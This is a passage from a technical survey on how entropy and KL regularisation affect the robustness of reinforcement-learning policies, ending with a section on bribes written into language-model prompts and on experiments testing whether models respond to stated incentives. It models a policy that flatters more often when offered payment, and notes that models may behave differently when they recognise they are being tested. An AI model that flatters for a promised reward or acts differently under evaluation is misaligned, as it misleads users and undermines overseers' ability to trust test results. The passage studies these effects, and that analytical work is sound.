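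Eysenbach and Levine's theorem also needs a correction. With β = 1, they allow the logarithm of the sum to reach a positive budget ε and state that the worst-case reward still equals the full entropy-regularised score. By the same proof as for KL above, a budget of ε lowers this guarantee by ε.

An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves a broader theorem. For any collection of rewards, there is a training reward whose maximum-entropy policy is optimal against the worst reward in the collection. The proof takes a robust policy π* and sets the training reward to log π*(a|s), whose softmax is π*. As the paper acknowledges, finding this reward requires solving the robust problem first, so the theorem doesn't show that maximum-entropy training on an arbitrary reward gives a robust policy.

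### Rewards that differ only by shaping

Potential-based shaping is a problem for all these sets because rewards that differ only by shaping rank policies identically. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that standard sets contain many such duplicates. They argue that an algorithm searching for the worst reward wastes steps on these duplicates, because noisy estimates move it in directions that don't affect behaviour. Their method keeps one reward from each group of equivalent rewards. In their experiments, it produced higher returns than other robust methods and smaller losses when they shifted the rewards.

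The choice of representative can change which policy is most robust. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent picks one of two actions, and each action's reward can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the rewards affects how policies rank, so they suggest either fixing the second reward at 0 or centring the pair on zero. Suppose the agent receives no other rewards. In the original set, the worst case is that both rewards are 0, and all policies do equally badly. If the second reward is fixed at 0, the most robust policy always takes the second action. If the pair is centred on zero, the most robust policy takes each action with equal probability.

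Their theorem that this simplification preserves the worst case assumes that shaping leaves every policy's total reward unchanged. This assumption fails here because adding the same amount to both rewards changes the total, and no later reward cancels the change. Which policy has the best worst case depends on the level of each reward as well as on how the policies rank under each one.

### Changes in the environment and in continuous time

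A deployed policy may also run in an environment that behaves differently from the one it was trained in. Derman and colleagues show that an ordinary penalty on the policy accounts only for uncertain rewards. To cover uncertain transitions, the penalty must also depend on the value of the states the agent could reach. On their 5 × 5 grid, a full robust planning run took 0.03 seconds with this penalty, compared with 118.6 seconds using repeated searches for the worst case. When the horizon is long, the method allows only small errors in the transitions. With 10 states and γ = 0.99, the radius of transition uncertainty must be below 0.0032.

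Eysenbach and Levine instead keep the entropy bonus and change the reward. They take its logarithm, divide by the number of steps, and add the entropy of the next state. By their theorem, exponentiating the resulting score and multiplying by the number of steps gives a lower bound on the total reward under a range of altered transitions. As stated, this bound is too high. Consider an agent with one state and one step that chooses evenly among ten actions, each worth 1. Its entropy-regularised score with the original reward is 3.3, but the theorem guarantees a total reward of at least 10. The budget causes the error again, and subtracting it before exponentiating gives a valid bound, which is at most 1 in this example.

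Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then added an obstacle at evaluation. The policy trained without an entropy bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes, and some of them still worked. Eysenbach and Levine stress that only fairly large entropy coefficients produced robustness. Rewarding variety in actions may also be the wrong approach for a blocked route. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that rewarding variety in the states visited improves robustness to structured, spatially correlated changes, which standard robust methods often overlook.

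*Regularity and stability of feedback relaxed controls*, by Reisinger and Zhang, studies a continuous-time problem in which an agent has finitely many actions and its state drifts and fluctuates randomly until it leaves a bounded region. Without regularisation, the best action can change abruptly between neighbouring states, and a slight error in the model can change it wherever two actions are nearly tied. With an entropy bonus or a similar exploration reward, the optimal policy varies continuously with the state. A change in the model then changes both the policy and its value by at most a constant times the size of the change.

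They also show that a policy computed in advance and then used in an altered system falls short of the new penalised optimum, again by at most a constant times the size of the change. If only the reward changes, the three-step argument at the start of this section gives a linear bound without any penalty. Their theorem contributes more by also covering changes in the system's dynamics.

In *Entropy Regularization Improves Policy Robustness in Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Acero and colleagues (2026) extend the worst-case guarantees to this setting, with rewards and transitions changing together. They prove that a stronger entropy bonus enlarges the set of changes covered, and that the guarantee doesn't depend on how often the agent acts. Their experiments, published in July 2026, tested control of a queueing network and market making, where a trader continually quotes prices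 to buy and sell. Entropy-regularised policies beat both a greedy policy and one that occasionally acts at random. But Cao and colleagues changed only the dynamics in these tests, not the reward, so the results support the intuition about varied routes more than they support any claim about incentives.

### An incentive written into the prompt

A new incentive can also appear as text in a fixed language model's prompt. For example, a user might add "I'll pay you $200 if you approve this" to the business plan prompt. This changes the model's input but not its weights or the reward function used to train it, and the payment is never used to calculate a reward.

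The theorems don't apply to this case, because the bounds on retraining compare two optima for the same prompt, and the floor compares two rewards for the same policy. The KL penalty doesn't help either, because it doesn't stop the reference model from responding differently to the prompt with and without the offer.

Suppose the reference policy flatters with probability 0.2 on the plain prompt and 0.5 when the prompt includes the offer. On both prompts, the reward is 0.5 for frankness and 0.6 for flattery.

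| β | Flattery, plain prompt | Flattery, with the offer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.525 | 0.309 |
| 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.326 |
| 0.01 | 0.9998 | 0.99995 | 0.0001 |

The strongest penalty, which made retraining most stable, preserves almost all of the reference model's sensitivity to the offer. The weakest penalty removes that sensitivity, because the policy flatters nearly every time with or without the offer. So a strong penalty doesn't protect against bribes in a prompt if the reference model responds to them.

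A weak penalty creates a different risk. The reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it may score the same response differently when the prompt mentions money, even if nobody intended to reward the policy for taking payment. If two responses are tied on the plain prompt and the offer puts one ahead by 0.01, the probability of that response rises from 50% to 99.995% at β = 0.001.

A developer can separate these two causes by running both prompts on the reference model and the trained one. At the penalised optimum, the change in a response's log-odds between the prompts equals the change under the reference model plus 1/β times the change in the response's reward lead. In the table, the offer raises the log-odds of flattery by 1.39 in both the reference model and each trained policy, so training did not add to the effect. A larger rise in the trained model would point to the reward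 model or to imperfect training.

### Evidence from stated incentives

The experiments on stated incentives mentioned earlier had mixed results. The null results in *Artificial Effort* and *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* are evidence against the claim that mentioning a reward always changes a model's behaviour. They are weaker evidence that models do not respond to incentives, because a model may already be performing as well as it can. It may also treat a promised payment as fictional, since it has no way to receive or spend money.

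The large shift in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* came from a change of units that should arguably have had no effect. A player who maximises expected payoff would act the same in any units. A player who chooses by softmax would, as the numbers grew, more often choose the action it expected to have the higher payoff. The five models often moved in opposite directions, which softmax choice could explain only if they expected different things of the other player. It seems at least as likely that the models were sensitive to the numbers themselves.

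Another objection is that a model may be responding to signs that it is being tested. Large round payments and short matrix games are common in published experiments, and a model trained on those publications may recognise the format. It could then ignore an offer it would act on in ordinary use, or do what it predicts the experimenter expects. In either case, neither a null result nor a large shift would be good evidence of how the model would behave in deployment.

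Better controls would help with part of this. One version of the prompt could make a payment depend on the answer, and another could say the same sum has already been paid. Both versions mention money and look equally artificial, so a difference between the responses is better evidence that the model is responding to the incentive. The experimenter could also put the incentive where it would appear in real use, such as in a customer's email or a company's bonus policy, and vary the wording so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase.

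When an experiment finds no effect, its sample size matters as much as its realism. With 100 responses per condition and a behaviour that occurs about half the time, the 95% confidence interval on the difference extends about 14 percentage points either way. An experiment needs about 1,600 responses per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 55%.
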